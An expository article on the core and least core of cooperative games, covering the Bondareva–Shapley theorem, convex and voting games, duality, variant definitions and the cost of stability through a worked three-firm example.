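# The least core of a cooperative game and how it is used to judge the sharing of value among coalitions

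## Cooperative games and the core

Cooperative game theory studies how people, firms, towns or other parties can divide the value they create together. One of its central tests is the core, the set of divisions under which no group of participants could have made more on its own than it receives. In some situations, no division passes this test. Theorists can then use the least core, the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible.

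### The model

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v. For each group S of players, v(S) is the value that the group could create alone, and v of the empty group is 0. A coalition is any non-empty group. The grand coalition is N itself, all the players together, and every other coalition is a proper coalition. An allocation is a list x of payments, x_i to player i, that adds up to exactly v(N). Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. The shortfall of S is then v(S) − x(S), what the coalition could make alone minus what it gets. (Many papers say "excess" or "deficit" instead, and some flip the sign.)

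Three firms, A, B and C, each make nothing alone. A and B together make 100, A and C make 90, B and C make 80, and all three make 120. How should they share the 120?

A single number can adequately describe what a coalition can achieve only if its members can split their value in any way they like, so that a unit given up by one player is a unit gained by another. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, describe this as assuming "an ideal money, free from income effects or transfer costs". If A could compensate B only with favours, or if every transfer were taxed, the figure of 100 would no longer describe what A and B can achieve.

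Agreements are also binding in cooperative game theory, whereas in non-cooperative game theory, the other branch of the subject, players can reach only self-enforcing agreements. Serrano (2007) distinguishes the branches this way in *Cooperative Games*, where cooperative theory assumes that a coalition can form and collect its value, and leaves out the moves by which it does so. For example, if A and B sign a contract to share 100 equally, the model assumes that both will keep to it.

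The assumption most likely to fail for real firms is that v(S) does not depend on what outsiders do. If C could start a price war when left out of a deal, what A and B earn together depends on C's reaction, and no single value of v(AB) is obviously right. Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, take v(S) to be the most that S can guarantee whatever the other players do. This definition gives a single value, but a pessimistic one. If A and B expect C not to retaliate, they have more reason to leave than v(AB) suggests. More general models allow for such spillovers between coalitions, but the theory of the core set out here does not.

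An allocation divides v(N), so the model also assumes that all the players work together. This is reasonable if the game is superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). The three firms meet this condition. The most they can get by splitting up is 100, with A and B together and C alone, compared with 120 when all three work together.

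### The core

An allocation x is in the core if no coalition has a positive shortfall. Formally, the core is the set of all x with

x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The core is empty for the three firms. An allocation in the core would have to give the pairs at least 100, 90 and 80, a total of 270. But each firm belongs to two of the three pairs, so adding up what the pairs receive counts every payment twice and gives 2 × 120 = 240, however the firms divide the 120. At least one pair therefore always receives too little.

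Now suppose the three firms together make 150 and everything else stays the same. The allocation that gives 60 to A, 50 to B and 40 to C is then in the core. The table compares it with an equal split of the original 120.

| Coalition | Makes alone | Gets from (40, 40, 40) when v(N) = 120 | Shortfall | Gets from (60, 50, 40) when v(N) = 150 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −40 | 60 | −60 |
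| B | 0 | 40 | −40 | 50 | −50 |
| C | 0 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| AB | 100 | 80 | 20 | 110 | −10 |
| AC | 90 | 80 | 10 | 100 | −10 |
| BC | 80 | 80 | 0 | 90 | −10 |

Many other divisions of the 150 are also in the core. B and C must receive at least 80 between them, so A can receive at most 70. By the same reasoning, B can receive at most 60 and C at most 50. Any division that respects these three caps and gives nobody a negative amount is in the core.

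Economists usually read the core as a set of stable outcomes. If a coalition has a positive shortfall, its members can leave, produce v(S) and share it so that each is better off than before. Under an equal split of 120, A and B get 80 between them but can make 100, so they leave and take 50 each. C, now with nothing, can offer A a partnership in which A gets 55 and C gets 35, and both prefer it. B can then offer C an even split of the 80 they can make together, which gives C 40 instead of 35. A can then offer B 50 each, which returns the firms to their first deal. Sharing the full 120 among all three firms does not end the process, because some pair can object to every division of it. Serrano therefore treats an empty core as a sign of strong instability.

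A bargaining procedure by Perry and Reny (1994), described by Serrano, gives this reading some support independent of the definition. Talks run in continuous time, and anyone may speak first. A speaker names a coalition that includes the speaker and proposes a division of its value. If all its members accept, they leave with their money, and otherwise the talks go on. Perry and Reny assumed self-interested players whose behaviour does not depend on the history of the talks. If the game and every smaller game among some of its players have a nonempty core, the outcomes of the procedure are exactly the core allocations. The condition on history is restrictive, but the procedure does not bind the players to respect the core.

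A stable division of value can be far from fair. Airiau's lecture notes *The Core* give the example of a two-player game in which each player makes 5 alone and the two make 20 together. The players are interchangeable, yet the core contains every division from (5, 15) to (15, 5). A player who receives only 5 could not do better alone, and the core conditions require nothing more than that.

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the idea of the core in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), long before it had that name. He studied traders who are free to drop one bargain for a better one, and he used the term "final settlements" for outcomes that no group of traders can improve on by dealing among themselves. For two traders, these lie on what he called the contract curve. Edgeworth also found that as the number of traders grows, the set of final settlements shrinks towards the outcomes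 of a competitive market, a result that Debreu and Scarf generalised in 1963.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a discipline, used a different solution, the stable set. No allocation in a stable set dominates another in the set, and every allocation outside it is dominated by one inside. One allocation dominates another if some coalition can secure it and all of that coalition's members prefer it. Estévez-Fernández (2011), in *New characterizations for largeness of the core*, notes that a game may have no stable set, or more than one, and that stable sets are difficult to compute. Donald Gillies arrived at the core while studying stable sets, in his 1953 Princeton thesis and a 1959 paper, and most authors credit him with it. But Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was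 the first to define the core as a solution in its own right, in 1955.

### Linear programs and the Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Counting each firm twice showed in two lines that the three-firm game has an empty core. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 independently used linear programming to show that a similar argument, using a weighted count of coalitions, works for every game with an empty core.

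A linear program is the problem of making a weighted sum of unknown quantities as small, or as large, as possible, subject to constraints that each compare some other weighted sum of the unknowns with a fixed number. To turn the core into one, set v(N) aside for a moment and look for the smallest budget that would leave no proper coalition short. For the three firms, with payments a, b and c:

minimise a + b + c
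subject to a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 90, b + c ≥ 80, and a, b, c ≥ 0.

If the smallest budget is at most v(N), the firms can make those payments and give any remainder to anyone, and the resulting allocation is in the core. If it is more than v(N), the core is empty.

The payments (55, 45, 35) satisfy all the constraints and total 135. No acceptable list of payments has a smaller total. Each firm appears in two pairs, so adding half of each pair's constraint gives a + b + c ≥ 50 + 45 + 40 = 135.

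This second step generalises. If the constraints, each multiplied by some non-negative number, add up to an inequality whose left side is the quantity to minimise, the right side is a lower bound on that quantity. Finding the multipliers that give the highest lower bound is also a linear program, known as the dual of the first. No lower bound can exceed a value that the quantity can achieve. By the strong duality theorem, the highest lower bound equals the quantity's minimum if both programs have at least one solution that satisfies their constraints.

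For a general game, the multipliers are weights λ_S ≥ 0, one for each proper coalition S. The weights are balanced if, for every player, the weights of the coalitions that contain that player add up to 1. A weight of ½ on each pair of firms is balanced, because each firm is in two pairs. A weight of 1 on each part of any partition of the players is also balanced. Shapley and Shubik give a four-player example with unequal weights, ⅓ on each of {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, and ⅔ on {2,3,4}.

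*Theorem (Bondareva–Shapley).* The core of a game is non-empty if and only if Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every system of balanced weights.

One direction takes a single line. If x is in the core, then

Σ_S λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ_S λ_S x(S) = Σ_i x_i (Σ_{S∋i} λ_S) = Σ_i x_i = v(N).

The first step holds because no coalition has a positive shortfall. The second collects the terms player by player, and the third uses balancedness.

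For the other direction, suppose that no system of balanced weights gives more than v(N), and consider the program

minimise Σ_i x_i subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every proper coalition S.

Adding these constraints with non-negative multipliers λ_S gives a lower bound on Σ_i x_i when each x_i ends up with a coefficient of exactly 1. Multipliers that meet these conditions are balanced weights, so the dual is to maximise Σ λ_S v(S) over all balanced weights. Both programs are feasible, because large enough payments to every player satisfy the first and a weight of 1 on each single-player coalition satisfies the second. By strong duality, the smallest budget equals the largest value of Σ λ_S v(S), which by assumption is at most v(N). Some list of payments therefore gives every proper coalition S at least v(S) and totals at most v(N). Giving any remainder to one player produces a core allocation.

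Fischer's lecture notes *Cooperative Games* prove the theorem in nearly this form and interpret the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time to distribute among coalitions, and a coalition that gets a fraction of its members' time earns that fraction of its value. Each of the three firms could spend half its time in each of its two partnerships. The partnerships would then earn 50 + 45 + 40 = 135, more than the 120 that the firms make by working together full time. This interpretation is only an aid to intuition. The theorem holds even if half a merger is worth nothing, because the weights are only multipliers in the proof.

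It is enough to check the minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection. Each has only one possible system of weights. With three players there are five to check. For the firms, the three working separately give 0, a pair plus the remaining firm gives 100, 90 or 80, and the three pairs at half weight give 135. Only the last exceeds 120. The number of collections grows quickly with the number of players. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024), in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*, report 42 minimal balanced collections for four players, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven, counting the grand coalition by itself as one. With more than a handful of players, analysts solve the linear program instead, though even that has a constraint for every coalition.

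A game can have an empty core for different reasons. Garcia-Segador and colleagues give an example of four companies that make 32, 25, 27 and 16 alone and 100 together, while the first three make 95 without the fourth. The individual figures add up to 100, so the only allocation that gives every company at least what it makes alone is (32, 25, 27, 16). That gives the first three 84 when they could make 95. The four would earn more, 95 + 16 = 111, if the first three worked together and the fourth worked alone, so at least on the estimated figures, they should not form the grand coalition. In the case of the three firms, by contrast, no way of splitting up earns more than staying together, yet the core is still empty.

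In another example, from Fischer's notes, the members of an expedition have found treasure, and it takes two people to carry one piece home. A coalition's value is the number of pairs it can form. If the number of members n is even and at least four, the core contains only the allocation that gives everyone ½. If n is odd and at least three, the core is empty. This can be shown by giving weight 1/(n − 1) to each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Every member is in n − 1 pairs, so the weights are balanced, and the weighted values of the pairs add up to n/2. The whole expedition can carry only (n − 1)/2 pieces, which is half a piece less, regardless of its size.

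The core of a market game is never empty, which partly explains why economists adopted the concept. Shapley and Shubik considered traders who start with some goods and can trade them for other goods or money. The value v(S) of a coalition S is the greatest total benefit its members can reach by trading among themselves. They assumed that each trader's utility is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles of goods is worth at least the corresponding average of their separate worths. Given balanced weights λ_S, let each trader hold the weighted average of the bundles they would hold in the coalitions they belong to. These averages add up to exactly the goods available because the weights are balanced, and they are worth at least Σ λ_S v(S) in total because utility is concave. The grand coalition can therefore always achieve at least the weighted total, so the core is non-empty.

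The same argument applies to any subset of the traders, so every smaller game inside a market also has a core. Shapley and Shubik also proved the converse, that any game with this property arises from some market. Having a core for the whole set of players is a weaker condition. In one of their four-player examples, any two of the first three players can make 1, and so can those three together. The game among those three has no core, for the same reason that the firms' game has none. All four players together make 2, and the allocation that gives each of them ½ is in the core.

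Cornet and Pintér (2026), in *On the Nonemptiness of the Core*, derive a version of the theorem for infinitely many players from the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Under the asset pricing theorem, prices are consistent with some linear valuation exactly when there is no arbitrage, meaning no portfolio that brings in money today and whose payoffs cancel out tomorrow. A system of balanced weights worth more than v(N) corresponds to such a portfolio, because its weighted coalitions add up to exactly one of each player, as N does, but are worth more than N. With infinitely many players, the theorem also requires a lower bound on v(S) that holds for every coalition S. Cornet and Pintér show by example that a balanced game can have an empty core without this condition.

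### Convex games

Some games have a core for a reason that requires no weights at all. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S ⊆ T and i is outside T.

In a convex game, the incentive to join a coalition grows as the coalition grows. Bankruptcy is a standard example. Several creditors together claim more than an estate is worth, and a coalition's value is what would remain of the estate if all the other creditors were paid in full, or 0 if nothing would remain. Airiau's notes show that every bankruptcy game is convex.

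A core allocation of a convex game can be found by having the players join one at a time, in any order, and paying each the value they add on arrival. The payments sum to v(N) because they are the successive increases in value from 0 to v(N). When a member i of any coalition S joins, the players already present include all the members of S who joined earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, i adds at least as much to this group as i would add to the earlier members of S alone. Summed over the members of S, the amounts they would add to the earlier members alone equal v(S). The total payment to S, x(S), is therefore at least v(S), as the core requires.

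Oyama's slides on Shapley's work, *Cores of Convex Games* (2023), then prove that these payment lists are exactly the corner points of the core. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) notes the converse: if all the lists lie in the core, the game is convex. The Shapley value pays each player the average of what the player adds over all possible orders, and is therefore the average of the lists. The core is a convex set, meaning that it contains every average of its members, so in a convex game it contains the Shapley value. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, described the value geometrically as the centre of gravity of the core's corner points.

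Convexity is a much stronger condition than having a core. The three-firm game is not convex at v(N) = 120, since A adds 100 to B alone but only 40 to B and C together. The game has a core once v(N) reaches 135, but it becomes convex only at 190. Between those values, the Shapley value may or may not be in the core. At 135 the core is the single allocation (55, 45, 35), while the Shapley value is (50, 45, 40), which gives A and B together 5 less than they could get on their own. At 150 the Shapley value is (55, 50, 45), and no coalition has a shortfall.

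Weaker forms of convexity do not guarantee a nonempty core, but they can make it much easier to find out whether the core is empty. In any game, a core allocation can pay a player at most what that player adds to the grand coalition, v(N) − v(N without i), because otherwise the other players would receive less than they could earn on their own. If these maximum payments add up to less than v(N), the core must be empty. For the firms, the maximums are 40, 30 and 20, which total 90 against the 120 to be shared, so their core is empty. In most games, passing this check does not prove that the core is nonempty. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) identifies a class of games, defined by a relaxed version of convexity, in which the core can be empty but the players' contributions to the grand coalition are enough to determine whether it is, without checking the balanced collections.

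### Games with only winners and losers

In a zero-one game, every coalition has value 1 or 0, and v(N) = 1. The obvious application is voting, where a coalition with enough votes to pass a bill wins a prize worth 1 and any other coalition gets nothing. The core is non-empty exactly when some player, called a veto player, belongs to every winning coalition.

If there is a veto player, paying that player the whole prize leaves no coalition with a positive shortfall, because every winning coalition contains the veto player and so receives 1, while losing coalitions need nothing. Now suppose there is no veto player but some allocation x is in the core. No payment in x is negative, since each player alone must get at least 0. For any player i, some winning coalition excludes i, and it must receive at least 1. This is the entire prize, so i gets 0. The same holds for every player, so the payments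 add up to 0 instead of 1, which is a contradiction, and the core is therefore empty. The argument also shows that in any core allocation the veto players share the whole prize and the others get nothing.

Serrano applies this to a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. If one party has 90 seats and five others have 2 each, the large party is in every winning coalition, and the only core allocation gives it the whole prize. If the large party has 35 seats and the other five have 13 each, the large party can win with two small ones, but four small parties can win without it. No party has a veto, so the core is empty. If the large party gets everything, the five small ones can take the prize and keep 0.2 each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself, and every later division can be upset in turn. The core is always empty under simple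 majority rule among three or more equal voters.

A higher voting threshold can make an empty core non-empty, but some of the allocations in it can be very uneven. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *The Core* describes four parties, A, B, C and D, dividing $100 million under a rule that requires an 80 per cent majority. The smallest winning coalitions are A, B and C together, and A, B and D together. Both need A and B, so any division of the money between those two is in the core, including one that gives A all of it. C and D get nothing in every core allocation, because A and B need only one of them to win and can choose either.

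## The least core as a linear program

No division of 120 satisfies all three pairs of firms, but some come closer than others. An equal split leaves A and B 20 short of what they could make without C. If A gets 50, B gets 40 and C gets 30, each pair is 10 short, and any other division leaves at least one pair more than 10 short. The least core extends this comparison to every cooperative game.

The idea comes from the study of markets. A market is certain to have a core if every trader's utility is concave, but real tastes can violate this condition: half a car and half a boat are worth less to most people than either one whole. Shapley and Shubik (1966), in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, studied markets without it. The core of such a market can be empty. They showed that a market with enough traders nevertheless has outcomes that no coalition can profitably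 upset, provided that upsetting them carries some small cost. To make this precise, they defined the ε-core, the set of allocations at which no proper coalition has a shortfall above ε:

x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every proper coalition S.

At ε = 0 the ε-core is the core. Raising ε loosens every constraint, so each ε-core contains all the ε-cores with a smaller ε. The least-core value ε* is the smallest ε at which the ε-core is non-empty, and the least core is the ε-core at ε*. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley named it in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, a RAND paper of 1977 published in its final form in 1979. Because the ε-cores are nested, the least core is also the intersection of all the non-empty ones, which is how *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes it.

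### The program and its solution for three firms

Finding ε* and an allocation that achieves it is a linear program:

minimise ε
subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every proper coalition S.

The unknowns are the n payments and ε, and any of them may be negative. The program has 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities, which is six for three players but more than a million for twenty, so large games need other methods.

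The program always has a solution. Any allocation satisfies the constraints if ε is large enough, and ε cannot fall without limit. To see why, add up the constraints for the players on their own, x_i ≥ v({i}) − ε. The payments total v(N), so v(N) ≥ Σ v({i}) − nε, and therefore

ε ≥ (Σ v({i}) − v(N))/n.

The linear program that defines the least core has feasible solutions and a bounded objective, so it attains its minimum and the least core is never empty. Schulz and Uhan (2013), in *Approximating the Least Core Value and Least Core of Cooperative Games*, give this argument for games in which the players share costs.

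For the three firms, with payments a, b and c that total 120, the constraints on the pairs are

a + b ≥ 100 − ε
a + c ≥ 90 − ε
b + c ≥ 80 − ε.

Adding the three constraints on pairs of firms gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 270 − 3ε. The left side is 240 for every allocation, so ε is at least (270 − 240)/3 = 10. At ε = 10 the right sides also add up to 240, so all three constraints hold with equality: a + b = 90, a + c = 80 and b + c = 70. Subtracting each of these from 120 gives c = 30, b = 40 and a = 50. These payments also satisfy the constraints on single firms, which require only that each payment be at least −10. So ε* = 10, and the least core contains the single allocation (50, 40, 30). In other games the least core can contain many allocations.

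### A negative value is a safety margin

If the three firms together make 150 instead of 120, the same sum gives 300 ≥ 270 − 3ε, so ε is at least −10. The allocation (60, 50, 40) achieves −10 by giving each pair exactly 10 more than it could make alone. When ε* is negative, as it is here, the grand coalition can give every proper coalition at least |ε*| more than it could make alone, whereas when ε* is positive, every allocation leaves some coalition at least ε* short of what it could make alone.

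When the core is non-empty, the least core is therefore a part of it. With the total fixed, two of the three payments determine the third, so the allocations lie in a plane. The core at v(N) = 150 is a triangle in this plane with corners (40, 60, 50), (70, 30, 50) and (70, 60, 20). Requiring a margin of 5 for every coalition shrinks the triangle to one with corners (50, 55, 45), (65, 40, 45) and (65, 55, 30). At a margin of 10 only the centre, (60, 50, 40), remains, and this point is the least core. With v(N) = 120, no allocation meets the constraints at ε = 0. A single point does at ε = 10, and it grows into a triangle as ε rises. The equal split (40, 40, 40) enters at ε = 20, on the triangle's edge.

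*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) notes that if ε* is negative, every least-core allocation lies in the relative interior of the core. Any small enough transfer of money between players therefore keeps the allocation in the core. But with four or more players, the least core need not be the part of the core farthest from its boundary in ordinary distance. Raising the required margin by one unit moves the boundary for a coalition of s of the n players by a distance of √(n/(s(n − s))). In a three-player game, this distance is the same for single players and pairs, but in a four-player game, the boundaries for pairs move less than the others.

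A margin is useful when the values v(S) are estimates. At (60, 50, 40), no pair would have a reason to leave even if an analyst had underestimated every pair's value by up to 10. At (70, 60, 20), which is also in the core, underestimating the value of B and C, or of A and C, by 1 would give that pair a reason to leave.

The margin can also affect whether people join. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) models households and firms that share locally generated electricity through an aggregator, a company that manages the exchange. The value of a coalition is what its members gain compared with acting separately. Nobody can share electricity without the aggregator, so if joining is free, the core always contains the allocation that gives the aggregator the whole gain. Under this allocation, users have no reason to leave or to join. Bigi and colleagues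 therefore look for allocations with a positive margin.

In one example, two producers can supply 10 and 90 units of electricity, two consumers can use 86 and 14, and each unit exchanged is worth 1. The largest possible margin is 14/3. One allocation with this margin pays each of the four users 14/3 and the aggregator the remaining 81⅓. The aggregator, the larger producer and the larger consumer could make 86 without the other two, and they receive 90⅔. Every user now gains from joining, though the aggregator still receives more than four fifths of the total.

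### The dual program

Adding up three constraints proved that no allocation of the 120 can bring the largest shortfall below 10. We can also show this by picking one of the three pairs at random, each with probability ⅓. On average, the chosen pair could make (100 + 90 + 80)/3 = 90 alone. Each firm has a ⅔ chance of being in the pair, so the pair receives ⅔ × 120 = 80 on average, no matter how the firms divide the 120. The average shortfall is therefore always 10, and the largest shortfall can never be less than the average.

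To do the same for any game, choose weights λ_S ≥ 0 on the proper coalitions that add up to 1 and cover every player by the same amount. In other words, the weights of the coalitions that contain player i must add up to some number κ that is the same for every i. Multiply each constraint, written as x(S) + ε ≥ v(S), by λ_S and add the results:

Σ λ_S x(S) + ε Σ λ_S ≥ Σ λ_S v(S).

Every player's payment appears in the first sum with total weight κ, so that sum is κx(N) = κv(N). The second term is just ε, since the weights add up to 1. Hence

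ε ≥ Σ λ_S v(S) − κv(N).

The dual program looks for the weights that make this lower bound as high as possible. By strong duality, the highest lower bound equals the minimum of the original program:

ε* = max Σ λ_S v(S) − κv(N),
subject to λ_S ≥ 0, Σ λ_S = 1 and Σ_{S∋i} λ_S = κ for every player i.

For the three firms, a weight of ⅓ on each pair gives each firm a total weight of κ = ⅔, so the lower bound on the largest shortfall is 90 − ⅔ × 120 = 10. The allocation (50, 40, 30) has a largest shortfall of exactly 10, so no other weights can give a higher bound.

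Dividing the weights by κ turns them into balanced weights, which cover every player by exactly 1. If μ_S = λ_S/κ, then the μ_S add up to 1/κ, and the formula becomes

ε* = max (Σ μ_S v(S) − v(N)) / Σ μ_S,

where the maximum is over all systems of balanced weights on the proper coalitions. The numerator is the quantity in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. It is positive for some system of weights exactly when the core is empty, so ε* is positive exactly when the core is empty. The least-core value adds a size to the theorem's yes-or-no answer, by dividing the excess by the total weight of the coalitions that produce it.

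As with the theorem, it is enough to check the minimal balanced collections. For the three firms these are the following five.

| Balanced weights | Total weight | Weighted value | Lower bound on ε when v(N) = 120 | Lower bound on ε when v(N) = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each of A, B, C | 3 | 0 | −40 | −50 |
| 1 on AB, 1 on C | 2 | 100 | −10 | −25 |
| 1 on AC, 1 on B | 2 | 90 | −15 | −30 |
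| 1 on BC, 1 on A | 2 | 80 | −20 | −35 |
| ½ on each pair | 1.5 | 135 | 10 | −10 |

The highest number in each of the last two columns is ε*.

The optimal weights also show which coalitions prevent the largest shortfall from being reduced further. At a least-core allocation, the weighted average of the shortfalls is ε* and no shortfall exceeds ε*, so every coalition with a positive weight has a shortfall of exactly ε*. Such a coalition therefore receives the same total at every allocation in the least core, and only the division of money inside the coalition and among the outsiders can vary. As a result, the least core has at least one dimension fewer than the set of all allocations. With three players, it is either a point or a line segment.

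As long as the same weights remain optimal, each additional unit of v(N) lowers ε* by κ. For the firms, κ is ⅔, so raising v(N) from 120 to 150 lowers ε* by 20, from 10 to −10. The core first becomes non-empty at v(N) = 135, where ε* reaches zero.

### Differences between papers

Authors define the least core in ways that look alike but can give different numbers, and sometimes different sets of allocations.

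Some papers reverse the sign of ε. Bigi and colleagues write the constraint as x(S) ≥ v(S) + ε and maximize ε, and *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) does the same. With this convention, the least-core value for the three firms would be −10 when v(N) = 120 and 10 when v(N) = 150, but the allocations are the same. In games where players share a cost, v(S) is usually what S would pay on its own, and the constraint becomes x(S) ≤ v(S) + ε. A positive ε then means that some coalition is worse off than it would be alone, as it does with x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε.

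The choice of which coalitions to include matters more. The empty coalition and the grand coalition have a shortfall of 0 at every allocation, so including either one prevents ε from being negative. If the core is non-empty, ε* is then 0 and the "least core" is the entire core. For the firms at v(N) = 150, this would mean the whole triangle instead of its centre. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026), a study of how to explain the output of image classifiers, defines the least core over all subsets of N and also requires ε ≥ 0. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026), by the same researchers in the same month, leaves out both coalitions so that ε* can be negative. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) includes the grand coalition in its definition but later derives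 a formula that can give a negative ε*. The formula is correct only if the definition leaves the grand coalition out. In every version, ε* is positive exactly when the core is empty, as Garcia-Segador and colleagues state. The versions differ only for games that have a non-empty core.

Some authors also restrict the payments. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, give an example with two players who make 2 and 0 alone but only 1 together. If payments can be negative, the allocation (1.5, −0.5) leaves each player 0.5 short, and no allocation makes the larger shortfall smaller. If payments cannot be negative, the first player gets at most 1 and is at least 1 short, so the least core value doubles from 0.5 to 1. A stricter rule, which the same group used in an earlier paper, requires each player to get at least what they could make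 alone. No allocation in this game satisfies that rule, because the players would need 2 in total and have only 1.

These restrictions change nothing for the three firms, since all the payments in the least core are positive. The restrictions matter when a player can do harm. For example, Kera and colleagues point out that methods requiring non-negative payments cannot give negative credit to a part of an image that misleads a classifier.

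### The least-core value as a cost of leaving

The constraint x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε is the ordinary core constraint for a coalition that must give up ε to leave. This loss might be the legal fees of ending a contract, the cost of setting up a new office, or a government tax on groups that break away. Schulz and Uhan interpret a positive ε* as the smallest such cost at which some allocation is stable. If every pair of firms must spend 10 to leave, (50, 40, 30) is stable. If leaving costs only 9, some pair would gain by leaving under any allocation.

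The cost of leaving is a lump sum for each departing coalition, so a single firm pays as much as a group of fifty. If the cost is large enough and the players choose a least-core allocation, no coalition leaves.

Bachrach and colleagues describe three hospitals that each need an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs $5 million and can serve two hospitals, while a larger one costs $9 million and can serve all three. The larger machine is cheaper than two standard ones. But however the hospitals divide the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and could save at least $1 million by buying a standard machine instead. The least-core value is therefore $1 million. If the city charged $1 million for permission to install a separate machine, the hospitals could pay $3 million each for the shared one and no pair would gain by leaving.

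An outside authority might also want to keep a group together when its members would do better apart. Schulz and Uhan give the example of firms that can process their jobs on one shared machine or buy their own. Congestion makes sharing more expensive for the firms, but every extra machine adds pollution. If the authority cannot easily put a price on the pollution, it can instead find the smallest charge on breaking away that would make sharing a single machine stable, which is ε*. This does not settle whether the charge is worth imposing, because ε* measures only what the firms gain by leaving, not the damage from their machines.

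### Losses per member and in proportion

Leaving does not always cost a lump sum. If every employee of a breakaway company has to move house, the cost rises with the number of people who leave. Shapley and Shubik also defined a version of the ε-core for this case, often called the weak ε-core, in which a coalition of |S| members accepts a shortfall of up to ε|S|:

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε|S| for every proper coalition S.

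For the three firms, adding the constraints on the pairs gives 240 ≥ 270 − 6ε, so the smallest possible ε is 5 per member. The allocation is again (50, 40, 30), because the binding constraints are all on two-member coalitions.

The loss can also be a proportion of the coalition's value. Suppose that a coalition keeps only a fraction θ of v(S) if it leaves, perhaps because the tax is a percentage of profits or because customers stay with the original firm. The constraints become

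x(S) ≥ θv(S) for every proper coalition S,

and the aim is to find the largest θ that some allocation satisfies. For the firms, 240 ≥ 270θ, so θ = 8/9. The allocation that achieves this is about (48.9, 40, 31.1). A and B are now 11.1 short and B and C are 8.9 short, in each case one ninth of what they could make alone.

Garcia-Segador and colleagues allow a different reduction for each coalition. They choose the reductions to minimize the sum of their squares, which gives the closest game by Euclidean distance that has a non-empty core. They use the core of that game as the solution to the original one. This avoids cutting the value of coalitions that had no complaint, but the reductions no longer correspond to a single fee or tax rate for everyone.

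### The cost of stability

An outside party can also make a game stable by adding money instead of penalising departures. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) define the cost of stability as the smallest subsidy Δ ≥ 0, paid only if all the players work together, that gives the game a non-empty core. All the players together then have v(N) + Δ to divide, while any smaller coalition S can still make only v(S).

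The three firms need a total of 135 to satisfy every pair, so the cost of stability is 15 and the payments become (55, 45, 35). For the hospitals, the cost of stability is $1.5 million. Each hospital then pays $2.5 million, so any two together pay $5 million, the price of a standard machine.

When the core is empty, the cost of stability is n times the smallest ε per member. If an allocation x satisfies the per-member constraints with this ε, paying every player ε more gives each coalition S an extra ε|S|, which covers its permitted shortfall, and raises the total by nε. Conversely, subtracting an equal share of the subsidy from each player's stable payment gives an allocation that satisfies the per-member constraints with that share as ε, so the share can't be less than the smallest ε. For the three firms, the smallest ε is 5, so the cost of stability is 3 × 5 = 15.

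The proportional measure contains the same information. If Δ is the cost of stability, multiplying stable payments that total v(N) + Δ by v(N)/(v(N) + Δ) makes them add up to v(N) and leaves every coalition with at least that fraction of its value. The largest such fraction is therefore θ = v(N)/(v(N) + Δ). For the firms it is 120/135 = 8/9. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) uses the inverse, 135/120, and calls it the relative cost of stability. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) collects these equivalences for games with an empty core. A program that finds any one of the three numbers also gives the other two, but the least-core value requires a separate calculation.

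The measures can give different allocations even if their numbers are equivalent. The four companies described earlier make 100 together, but the first three could make 95 without the fourth, which makes 16 alone. Suppose that every other group of them makes only what its members could make separately. The first three and the fourth could then make 111 apart, 11 more than all four make together, and the measures divide this shortfall differently.

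| Measure | What coalition S must receive | Result for the three firms | Payments to the three firms | Total for the first three of the four companies | Payment to the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least core | v(S) − ε | ε = 10 | 50, 40, 30 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| Loss per member | v(S) − ε\|S\| | ε = 5 | 50, 40, 30 | 86.75 | 13.25 |
| Proportional loss | θv(S) | θ = 8/9 | 48.9, 40, 31.1 | 85.6 | 14.4 |
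| Subsidy | v(S), with v(N) + Δ to share | Δ = 15 | 55, 45, 35 | 95 | 16 |

The least core treats each coalition as one party, whatever its size, so the fourth company bears half of the loss and the other three together bear the other half.

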